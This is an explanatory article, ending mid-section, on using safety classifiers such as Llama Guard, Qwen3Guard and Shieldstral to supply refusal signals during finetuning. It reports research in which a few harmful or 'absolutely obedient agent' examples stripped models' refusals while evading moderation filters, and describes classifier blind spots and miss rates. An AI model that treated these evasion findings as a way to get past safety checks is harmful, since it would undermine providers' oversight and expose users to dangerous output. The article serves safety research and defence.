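# Using safety classifiers such as Llama Guard as the source of refusal signals in finetuning

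## Why finetuning needs a source of refusal signals

Safety classifiers are language models trained to label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the best known. Companies built them to screen chatbots' inputs and outputs, and researchers have since used their labels in finetuning, the further training that adapts a finished language model to a particular job. The labels serve as a refusal signal, which is any information used in training to teach a model when or how to decline a request. Finetuning needs such a signal because it otherwise tends to erode the refusals that the developer built into the model.

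### Base models and safety-aligned models

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions, and nobody has yet trained it to decline. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) describes a gap between predicting the next token and being helpful, truthful and harmless.

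Developers narrow that gap with more training, on written examples of good answers and often on people's preferences between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Safety training is the part that deals with harmful requests. In a typical training pair from *Antibody* (2026), the prompt asks how to make a bomb and the target response is a one-line apology and refusal. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that the training must also cover harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would be safe but useless. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones is called safety-aligned. Google publishes its Gemma models with and without this training, and advises most users to start from the instruction-tuned version to inherit its basic safety tuning.

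Whether the inheritance survives depends on what finetuning optimises, which is usually the cross-entropy loss. Each training example consists of a prompt x and a target response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss adds up, over the response, how improbable the model found each target token:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the target response opens with "Sorry", that token adds about 0.1 to the loss when the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when the probability is 0.01. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the total loss, which makes "Sorry" more likely next time. If the target opens with "Sure", training makes "Sure" more likely and therefore "Sorry" less likely, since the probabilities must sum to one. The loss doesn't measure harm, so training moves the model towards whatever responses the examples contain.

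### Finetuning as a service

Many customers finetune through the company that owns the model. In Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the procedure is short. The customer uploads a file of examples, ideally at least 100 to 500 of them, chooses a Gemini model and a few settings such as the number of passes over the data, and gets back a tuned model with its own endpoint, the address to which software sends requests. (Documentation of this kind often calls the starting model a "base model" even when it has already had safety training, which is a looser use of the term.)

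*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) describes this in the general form that much of the research uses. A provider starts with a safety-aligned model, trains it on a user's data, and returns the result. The provider wants to preserve the original model's safety but does not control the data, which could be 100% harmful if the user is malicious or under 5% harmful if the user is careless. The finished model usually stays on the provider's machines and users reach it over the internet, so the provider remains responsible for what the model produces, as *Surgery* (2026) stresses.

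According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the Azure service screens uploaded examples for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and the job fails if the harmful content exceeds a set severity. After training, the service runs simulated conversations with the new model and blocks its deployment if too many responses are harmful. These checks can stop a job or a release, but they do not change what the model learns during training.

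OpenAI is winding down the finetuning platform that early research studied, according to a notice in its *Supervised fine-tuning*. Organisations new to finetuning have been unable to use the platform since May 7, 2026, and under OpenAI's timetable, existing customers can't create new jobs from January 6, 2027. The problem remains because other services continue and anyone can finetune a model whose weights are public.

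### How little data removes refusals

Harmful finetuning is finetuning on data that weakens a model's refusals, whether or not the user intends it. A few examples can be enough. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) finetuned safety-aligned models on ten harmful examples with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then tested the models on three public collections of harmful prompts that did not overlap with the ten. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 69% to 75% of them. In a separate run that tracked the same model through ordinary finetuning, its compliance rate before any training was 7%. Gemma-2-9B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied at rates similar to Llama's after finetuning, so the larger model was no more resistant.

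Three years earlier, Qi and colleagues had produced the same effect by paying OpenAI less than $0.20 to finetune GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote 330 harmful test prompts covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counted the share that received a 5. Ten harmful training examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after ten examples (five weight updates) and to 80.3% after fifty. The scoring differs from that in *RefusalGuard*, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but in both experiments a handful of examples outweighed the thousands or more used in safety training.

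Finetuning on harmless data also makes models less safe, though to a lesser degree. After Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on school mathematics problems, it complied with 34% to 39% of the harmful prompts. Medical questions had nearly the same effect. Qi and colleagues had earlier found that finetuning on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. They also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests. After ten passes over these examples, the rate was 87.3%, and none of the moderation tools they tried had flagged any of them.

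The damage to safety is easy to overlook because the model does well on the customer's own task. A customer who finetunes for mathematics will test mathematics, and *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* notes that a provider who looks only at task performance will not see the loss. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that most well-meaning developers probably do not know they are deploying a less safe model.

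Putting refusals back into the data reduces harmfulness. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 pairs of harmful requests and refusals into their 100 harmful examples, the harmfulness rate after training fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. That is a large improvement from a crude refusal signal, but the rate is still more than ten times that of the original model.

### The two parts of a refusal signal

Those 100 pairs showed the model which requests to decline (the decision) and what to say instead (the reply). Experiments on damaged models show how the two can be separated.

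Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, finetuned three models on 300 harmful examples each. They then fitted probes, small linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the later layers, the probes reached an AUC above 0.97 on all three models, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). The same models still complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a coding benchmark. Because the researchers fitted new probes to each model, the result shows that the activations still contain the information needed to recognize harmful requests, but not whether the models use it.

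Much of the information a model uses to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones does not come from safety training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, ran probes on base models and found AUCs of 0.907 to 0.944, against 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-aligned versions of the same models. A classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84 on these prompts. After harmful finetuning, a probe fitted beforehand still ranked most prompts in the right order, but its cut-off between harmful and harmless was now in the wrong place, and its accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of 72 tests. So a model may hold most of the information it needs to tell the two apart and still need a signal to set the cut-off.

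The reply needs its own refusal signal, one that covers its whole length. Tian and colleagues sorted 110 harmful requests by how likely one of their finetuned models was to open with a refusal. For 32 requests that likelihood was above 90%, yet in 22 of those cases the model began to refuse and then produced the harmful content. Training that covers only the first few words of the reply does not prevent this failure.

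A safety classifier's label can inform the decision to refuse, but it doesn't supply the wording of the reply. The label also indicates safety, which is a broader category than refusal. Lee and colleagues scored about 91,000 responses to harmful prompts with both Llama Guard and a detector of explicit refusals. The two disagreed on about a tenth of the responses, mostly because Llama Guard rated a response safe when the detector found no refusal in it.

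### Where the signal can come from

People are the most direct source because they can both mark the requests to decline and write the refusals. This work is slow and costs money, and *Shape it Up!* adds that a provider may avoid a hand-made safety set for fear of over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. The set need not be large, at least when it is not used alone. Tian and colleagues propose a defence that uses eight trusted examples together with a frozen copy of the safety-aligned model.

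That copy is itself a source of refusal signals. A safety-aligned model will decline a harmful request, and its refusal can go straight into the training data as text. The model in training can also learn to match the probabilities that the safety-aligned model gives to every possible next token, which is called distillation. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone. A written target specifies only that the next token is "Sorry", while the safety-aligned model might give 0.6 to "Sorry", 0.3 to "I" (as in "I can't help with that") and almost nothing to "Sure".

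Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. It is the average, over tokens, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of one of the models, here the one in training. Suppose a frozen reference model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. The divergence is 0 if the finetuned model gives the same probabilities, about 0.5 if it gives each word 0.5, and about 1.8 if it swaps the two numbers. Adding the divergence to the loss penalises the model for drifting away from the reference.

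The provider of a finetuning service already has a safety-aligned model, the one that finetuning starts from. Someone who trains a base model from scratch may not have one, so the appeal of a classifier is clearest for them. Llama Guard and similar classifiers can be downloaded and run over any dataset without new human labels. A classifier is also independent of the model being trained. Finetuning on the customer's examples changes that model's weights but not the classifier's, so the classifier applies the same standard to every example, however far the model has drifted.

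A consistent standard can still be inaccurate. Of the 100 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17, while GPT-4, prompted with a usage policy and a scoring guide, gave all 100 examples its highest harmfulness score. Such errors are usually measured by precision, recall and the F1 score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples are harmful, and a classifier flags 120 examples, of which 80 are harmful. The 20 harmful examples it didn't flag are misses (false negatives), and the 40 harmless ones it flagged are false alarms (false positives). Precision is the share of flagged examples that are harmful, 80 out of 120 or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flagged, 80 out of 100 or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, twice their product divided by their sum, which is 73% here. The harmonic mean is closer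 to the lower number, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 score by flagging everything.

F1 weights false alarms and misses equally, but they affect finetuning differently. A false alarm removes a useful example or, if the trainer replaces the response with a refusal, teaches the model to decline something harmless. A miss puts a harmful example into the training data labeled as safe. On a test set made up only of harmful examples, *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* reports a miss rate of 3% for IBM's Granite Guardian-3.1-2B and 18% for Llama Guard-3-8B. At Llama Guard's rate, 100 harmful uploads would leave 18 in the training set, more than the ten that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri needed.

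## How Llama Guard and similar classifiers label text

Llama Guard is a language model that labels text by predicting the next token. Its input is an instruction containing the conversation to classify, and the first word of its output is either "safe" or "unsafe". *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which Meta released in December 2023. Later versions and most rival classifiers use the same basic design.

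### One classification, step by step

In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from the zoo. To label the exchange, a program fills in a template with four parts. The first is the task, which is to check either the user's or the chatbot's messages for unsafe content. The second is a numbered list of harm categories with a description of each, and the third is the conversation. The fourth is the output format: "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the second.

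If the task is to classify the user's message, the correct output is "safe", because asking how to buy a tiger breaks none of the rules. The correct output for the chatbot's message is "unsafe" followed by "O3", the code for criminal planning.

Researchers call such a list of categories a harm taxonomy. Llama Guard's original taxonomy has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues offer it as a sample because companies have no common standard. A developer can paste in a different list without retraining the model.

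A "safe" label therefore means only that the text violates nothing on the list. To train this behavior, Meta's researchers removed a random selection of the categories that the text did not violate from some training examples. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the correct label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not just memorize the codes. If the list has only one category, the model detects only that kind of harm.

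### From two logits to a probability

The word "safe" doesn't show how close the call was. Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Since "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, a program can take their two logits and ignore the rest:

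p(safe) = e^z(safe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe)) = sigmoid(z(safe) − z(unsafe))

Here z is a logit and sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d). The probability depends only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 21 and 19 give a probability of 0.88, as do logits of 3 and 1, because both pairs differ by 2. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of −2 gives 0.12, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for any set of label words, including the "yes" and "no" that some classifiers use. According to the model card reproduced in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta instead uses the first token's probability as the score, calculated over the whole vocabulary rather than just the two label words. A well-trained classifier puts nearly all its probability on those two words, so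 the results should be almost the same.

The trainer turns the probability into a label by choosing a cut-off, usually 0.5. A trainer who is more worried about keeping harmful data than about losing safe data could keep only examples with a p(safe) above 0.9, which would exclude the example with a logit difference of 2. The calculation also works on an unfinished response. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* uses this to obtain a score that changes as the response goes on.

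Moving the cut-off helps only if the classifier's probabilities reflect how likely it is to be right. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. To measure calibration error, researchers group predictions by confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of correct labels. They then average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. For example, if a group has 100 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and 80 are correct, its gap is 15 points. Liu and colleagues tested nine classifiers on twelve datasets and found most of them overconfident. Most of Llama Guard 3's predictions had a confidence above 90%, and its average calibration error was 16 points on prompts and 24 on responses.

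The more recent *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports smaller errors on a different mix of datasets: 9.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, 12.7 for Llama Guard 4, and 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard, a classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team. It also reports log loss, the cross-entropy loss on the correct labels averaged over the examples, which rises steeply when a classifier is confident and wrong. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.47 and Llama Guard 4 scored 1.69. A classifier that gave 0.5 to everything would score 0.69, so Llama Guard 4 must have given some correct labels a probability very close to zero. If one of those examples is harmful and has a p(safe) of 0.999, a stricter cut-off can't catch it.

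One remedy, temperature scaling, divides both logits by a constant chosen on labelled data. With a constant of 2, a difference of 2 between the logits becomes 1, and the probability of the higher-scoring label falls from 0.88 to 0.73. This makes the classifier less confident without changing which label it assigns at a cut-off of 0.5. Liu and colleagues found temperature scaling useful mainly for labels on responses.

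### Prompt harm, response harm and refusal

Llama Guard labels both prompts and responses. To switch from labeling prompts to labeling responses, developers change one word in the instruction, from "User" to "Agent". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells developers to leave out the chatbot's response when they check a prompt, and to include the prompt for context when they check a response.

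Whether the response is a refusal is a separate question. The labels can combine in several ways, as two requests show:

| Request | Response | Prompt | Response label | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | Declines | Unsafe | Safe | Yes |
| How to make a bomb | Gives instructions | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| How to make a bomb | Describes the history of explosives | Unsafe | Safe | No |
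| How to make a cake | Gives a recipe | Safe | Safe | No |
| How to make a cake | Declines | Safe | Safe | Yes |

Llama Guard provides the first two labels but not the third. The recipe and the pointless refusal in the last two rows therefore receive the same labels, and a trainer using only these labels cannot detect over-refusal. A classifier that provides all three can identify the last row as a refusal of a safe request.

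A refusal can be unsafe under Llama Guard's original guidelines. If a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, the guidelines treat any response without links to health resources as a violation, even a supportive one, so "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would be unsafe.

People also find refusals harder to label than most harms. Three human annotators labeled each prompt and response in part of the training data for Granite Guardian, IBM's family of classifiers. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) report in *Granite Guardian* that the annotators' agreement score was 0.69 for whether a response was a refusal, compared with 0.86 for violence and 0.88 for unethical behavior. Some of the disagreement may come from responses that decline one part of a request and answer another.

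### What Meta trained Llama Guard on

Meta started from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations about harmful topics. It kept only the first human message of each conversation and had an internal Llama model write new responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, the staff who look for ways to make its models misbehave, then labeled the prompt and the response in each pair as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category.

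The resulting dataset had 13,997 labelled pairs, three quarters for training and the rest for testing. About half of the prompts were safe. The harmful prompts were spread very unevenly across categories, with 3,915 under criminal planning and 166 under illegal weapons. Only 89 were under self-harm, so the guideline about health resources had very few examples.

Meta finetuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on this data for 500 steps, or roughly one pass. The dataset was entirely in English and small compared with those used for later classifiers.

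### Versions of Llama Guard

Meta kept the separate instructions for user and agent messages in Llama Guard 2. Meta lists three Llama Guard 3 models, two for text with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and one with 11 billion that also takes images. All three use the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The 8-billion-parameter model covers eight languages and also checks the use of search and code tools.

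Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, runs on a single GPU and can judge text and images together. Meta released it on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. It can directly replace the two larger Llama Guard 3 models, but Meta still recommends the smallest Llama Guard 3 model for phones and similar devices. Its developers optimized it for English text, so anyone training on data in other languages has to test it first.

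Llama Guard 4 is the current version. Meta calls it the latest safeguard model, and the menu of the developer documentation around Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* lists no later one. That documentation is recent enough to include Muse Glimmer, a model whose release Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) dates to August 10. (Prompt Guard 2 is a different tool. It consists of two much smaller models that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and malicious instructions hidden in other text. It labels text "benign" or "malicious" and has no harm taxonomy.)

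Llama Guard's taxonomy has changed more than its method. Meta's current list has 14 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections and code interpreter abuse. The smallest Llama Guard 3 model has 13, which come from the MLCommons list according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. Meta added the code category.

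Some of these rules are a poor match for what a finetuned model should refuse. The full description of "specialized advice" forbids specialized financial, medical or legal advice. Applied literally, it would flag much of the training data of a customer who wants a medical assistant, and replacing the flagged responses with refusals would ruin the product. A trainer who knows the category is there can delete it from the list or rewrite its description.

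### How Qwen built Qwen3Guard

Qwen (2025) announced Qwen3Guard on September 23. The classifier comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and covers 119 languages and dialects. One variant, Qwen3Guard-Gen, works much like Llama Guard, taking an instruction as input and generating text as output. When it classifies a response, the output also includes a line labeling whether the response is a refusal. The taxonomy overlaps with Meta's but adds jailbreaks (for prompts only) and politically sensitive topics, defined as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures.

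Qwen3Guard's training set has more than 1.19 million samples, about 85 times as many as Llama Guard's. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), language models wrote many of the prompts. The team gave them keywords such as "TNT" to vary the prompts. It also asked for pairs with almost the same wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat "how to make" as a sign of harm.

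Unsafe responses were harder to find because safety-aligned models seldom write them. IBM had already faced this shortage when an early version of Granite Guardian flagged only 409 of 11,000 responses as unsafe. Qwen's researchers used a base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Base, to generate unsafe responses.

The Qwen team labelled the data mostly with other Qwen models. Several versions, including Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, labelled each sample, and the team combined their answers by voting. The team tuned the procedure on a small set of human labels, and the combined safety labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. This agreement is high, but with this many samples even a small error rate leaves tens of thousands of wrong labels.

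Qwen3Guard's third class, "controversial", is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. The researchers had few examples of it, so they constructed the class in several steps:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On the first half they trained a strict classifier and a loose one, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Both classifiers labelled the second half, and wherever their labels conflicted, the example became "controversial".
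4. The researchers then swapped the halves and did the same again.

The method works because the mix of training data affects which borderline cases a classifier labels unsafe. Doubling the share of safe examples moved some of these cases from unsafe to safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* then describes the strict classifier as the one trained with extra safe examples, which contradicts this finding and is probably a mistake. In a last round of cleaning, a teacher model, Qwen3-32B, corrected labels, which raised average F1 scores by roughly half a point to one point.

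The "Controversial" label marks cases where two Qwen classifiers disagreed, not cases where people did. A trainer can still use the label by counting these cases as unsafe (Qwen calls this strict mode), counting them as safe (loose mode), or setting them aside for a person to check. Either mode can give better results, depending on how the test data was labelled, so neither is a neutral default.

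### Labels for every token

The other variant, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels a response while a chatbot is still writing it. It uses two small classifiers attached to the last layer of a Qwen3 model, one for the prompt and one for the response, and doesn't generate words. After each new token, the response classifier outputs probabilities for safe, controversial and unsafe, along with a harm category.

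Training Qwen3Guard-Stream required a label for every token, and people rarely agree on the exact word at which a text turns harmful. Qwen automated the search for that point. Several language models continued each unsafe response from every position in it, and Qwen3Guard-Gen labelled the results. A position became a candidate for the point where the response turned harmful if at least 85% of the continuations from it were labelled unsafe or controversial.

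Using continuations alone would mark the harm too early, since some models continue even an innocent opening with harmful text. Qwen3-235B-A22B therefore also judged the text up to that point, with instructions not to guess what came next. The first token that failed both tests marked the boundary. All tokens before it were labeled safe, and the rest received the label of the whole response.

People marked the first harmful sentence in 813 responses, and the classifier's first warning fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of responses. The classifier warns only after it flags two tokens in a row, to avoid false alarms. Responses that included a model's written reasoning were harder, with about 67% detected within the first 128 tokens. The streaming variant's F1 scores average around two points below those of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which sees the whole response. But the streaming variant processes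 each token only once, while a classifier like Llama Guard has to reprocess the whole response each time it grows.

### WildGuard and Granite Guardian

WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter classifier from 2024, labels prompts, responses and refusals. Its refusal labels are about as accurate as Qwen3Guard's, and Qwen's researchers used WildGuard to measure how often a model they had trained declined requests.

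Granite Guardian checks for one named risk at a time and outputs "Yes" or "No". Its risks include bias, profanity, violence and jailbreaks, and some unrelated to safety, such as answers that aren't supported by the documents they cite. It also has a broad category for general use called "harm". Padhi and colleagues give the prompt "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as an example of harm. Someone locked out of their own phone might ask the same thing, and a model trained to refuse everything in this category would refuse them too.

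IBM's researchers also used the classifier's probabilities to decide which examples people should label next. After a first round of 7,000 prompt-response pairs, they sent annotators 1,000 examples for which an early version had given "Yes" and "No" nearly equal probability. A trainer with a small budget for human labels could use the same method on finetuning data, although it would miss errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

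### Policies supplied at run time

Llama Guard accepts a custom list of categories, but it was trained on one taxonomy. Newer classifiers are trained on many policies so that developers can write a new policy when using them. Mistral AI released the weights of Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier of this kind, in August 2026. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* points out that the same content can be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform.

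Shieldstral takes an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question, and the text or image to judge. The question might be whether the content promotes violence or whether the assistant refused the request, so one model can handle prompt harm, response harm and refusal. The formula above converts the logits of "yes" and "no" into a score. If the question is "Is this content harmful?", the score is the probability of harm, and p(safe) is one minus the score.

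Shieldstral's developers paired the same text with different questions to make the model attend to the question. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes how a language model rewrote harmless texts so that each one violated a chosen rule but not a closely related one. Each rewritten text then appeared twice in the training data, with "yes" as the answer to one question and "no" to the other. In a similarly constructed test, the correct answer for a description of a kidnapping is "no" when the question is about physical harm. A "no" to a narrow question is therefore little evidence that a model should answer the request, and anyone who uses Shieldstral to filter training data needs a broad question or a set of narrow ones.

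*SingGuard* (2026) gives its classifier a conversation and a full policy, written as a set of rules, instead of a question. The classifier outputs a label (safe or unsafe), the title of the rule that the text breaks, and an optional explanation based on the policy. If no rule covers the risk, the correct label can be "safe" even for very dangerous content. GuardReasoner and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and gpt-oss-safeguard takes a developer's own policy as input. Generating reasoning takes more computation than reading two logits, and the extra computation grows with the size of the dataset.

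These classifiers are attractive for finetuning because a trainer can write down what the finished model should refuse and use that text as the policy. The labels then come closer to the decision the trainer wants the model to learn, but the trainer must write complete rules.

### Classifiers that depend on safety-trained models

Many safety classifiers are built using safety-aligned models. Qwen3Guard is the clearest example. It was finetuned from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3, on labels that other instruction-tuned models voted on and another Qwen model corrected. Its judgments therefore largely reflect what Qwen's chat models had already learned to treat as harmful, and a team that trains a base model on its labels still relies indirectly on someone else's safety training.

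Shieldstral depends less directly on other models. Most of its 54.1 million training samples came from public datasets that were already labeled, but the developers had a language model check those labels and removed the samples on which it disagreed. This removes many mislabeled samples, but also those where the original label was right and the checking model was wrong. Those are the samples that could have trained the classifier to label correctly where the checking model fails.

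Llama Guard avoids this dependence because Meta's staff labelled the original data by hand and finetuned the pretrained Llama 2, not the chat version. The later versions also start from pretrained models. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down the pretrained Llama 4 Scout, according to the model card that NVIDIA reproduces. When Inan and colleagues asked the unmodified Llama 2 to classify a set of user prompts, it produced only malformed output. Finetuning on roughly 10,500 human-labelled training pairs turned it into a working classifier.

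Inan and colleagues did not train Llama Guard to refuse requests. They warn that it may produce unethical or unsafe language if someone uses it as a chatbot, because it has had no safety training for conversation.

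## How accurate the labels are on real user prompts

The best safety classifiers now make few mistakes on prompts that are plainly harmful or harmless. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Granite Guardian caught 93.1% and WildGuard 92.5%, and each flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 caught only 70.4% and flagged 2.0% of the harmless prompts.

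Prompts from real users are harder to classify. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline content and did not test on live traffic. Researchers who want real prompts still use ToxicChat, a 2023 collection, and most classifiers score much lower on it.

### Blunt requests and real conversations

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores (out of 100) for several classifiers on the same collections of English prompts. ShieldGemma is Google's family of safety classifiers.

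| Classifier | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 99.0 | 76.4 | 71.5 | 79.5 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 97.2 | 73.0 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 51.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 98.9 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| ShieldGemma (27B) | 57.3 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 80.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 100.0 | 88.9 | 91.4 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
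| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 98.5 | 85.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 |

Both Llama Guard models score nearly perfectly on HarmBench but about 45 points lower on ToxicChat. Part of the gap arises because HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, as it was built to test whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. A classifier can't produce false positives on it, so precision is always 100% and the F1 score depends only on recall. Llama Guard 3's F1 score of 99.0 corresponds to a recall of about 98%, but a program that flagged every prompt would score 100.

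ToxicChat consists of prompts that people typed to a chatbot. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of real conversations labelled for toxicity and jailbreak attempts. According to *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), people labelled 5,654 of the prompts in the current version, and the dataset has no labels for the chatbot's responses. A ToxicChat score therefore shows only how well a classifier labels prompts.

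Much of the harmful material in ToxicChat, such as sexual content and harassment, is unlike a request for bomb-making instructions. Suleymanov and colleagues sampled 270 entries, 180 labeled as toxic and 90 as jailbreaks. Sexual content accounted for 53 entries and harassment for 21. Someone who asks for an explicit story or insults the chatbot may break its rules without asking for anything dangerous, and a classifier that looks mainly for dangerous requests will miss such prompts.

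This may be why ShieldGemma beats WildGuard and both Llama Guard models on the real prompts in ToxicChat, even though it comes last on HarmBench by a wide margin. A ranking based on blunt requests can be nearly useless for choosing a classifier to label customers' data.

### When harmful prompts are rare

The share of harmful prompts also affects the score. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on 362 toxic and 2,286 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, so about 14% were harmful. A careless customer's finetuning data might contain a much smaller share.

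Suppose 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful prompts, but because harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, it also flags 495 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged prompts are harmful, so its precision is about 15%.

The F1 score here is 26. If the same classifier labelled 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, it would catch 4,500 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 250 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 95% and an F1 score of 92. If 14% of the prompts were harmful, as in ToxicChat, its F1 score would be 81. The classifier's two error rates are the same in all three cases, so the scores differ only because the share of harmful prompts changes.

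A trainer should therefore look for recall and the false-alarm rate, which can be applied to any mix of harmful and harmless prompts, rather than rely on F1 scores from a test with a different mix. The two rates can also show whether a low F1 score is due to harmful prompts being rare. With the rates that Waibl and colleagues measured for Llama Guard 4, its F1 score at ToxicChat's mix would be about 77. It scored 51.3, so the real prompts must be harder for it, or the people who labelled them must have used different rules.

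Small tests give only a rough idea of the false-alarm rate. Qwen3Guard raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, but its true rate could still be as high as 1.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, it would raise 129 false alarms in the example above against 95 correct flags, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take thousands of harmless prompts.

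How much these errors matter depends on what each costs. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compares classifiers by the formula

R = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

where R is the average cost per item, π is the share of harmful items, FA is the false-alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. In the example, π is 0.01, FA is 0.05 and Miss is 0.10, so R is 0.0495 + 0.001λ. The ten misses cost as much as the 495 false alarms only when λ is about 50.

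With a smaller λ, a very lax labeller can score best under the formula. Hu also tested general-purpose language models not trained specifically for moderation. One of these, OLMo-2-7B, missed 54% of harmful items but flagged only 10% of harmless ones, so it scores best of the six models when harm is rare. If 1% of items are harmful, Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model in the group, scores better than OLMo-2-7B only once a miss counts about 19 times as much as a false alarm.

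In finetuning, λ may well be larger than that. A false alarm usually loses one training example out of thousands, whereas ten harmful examples were enough to undo a model's refusals when Asif and Mohammadi Amiri trained on nothing else. The ten that the classifier misses here would be mixed with more than 9,000 harmless examples, which may weaken their effect. A trainer who can afford it can have people check the 585 flagged prompts, which is much less work than reading all 10,000. That would recover the 495 harmless prompts but would not find the ten misses.

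### One classifier, two policies

Comparing Qwen3Guard's scores in strict and loose modes can show how much a score depends on policy, because the modes differ only in whether they count "controversial" prompts as unsafe or safe.

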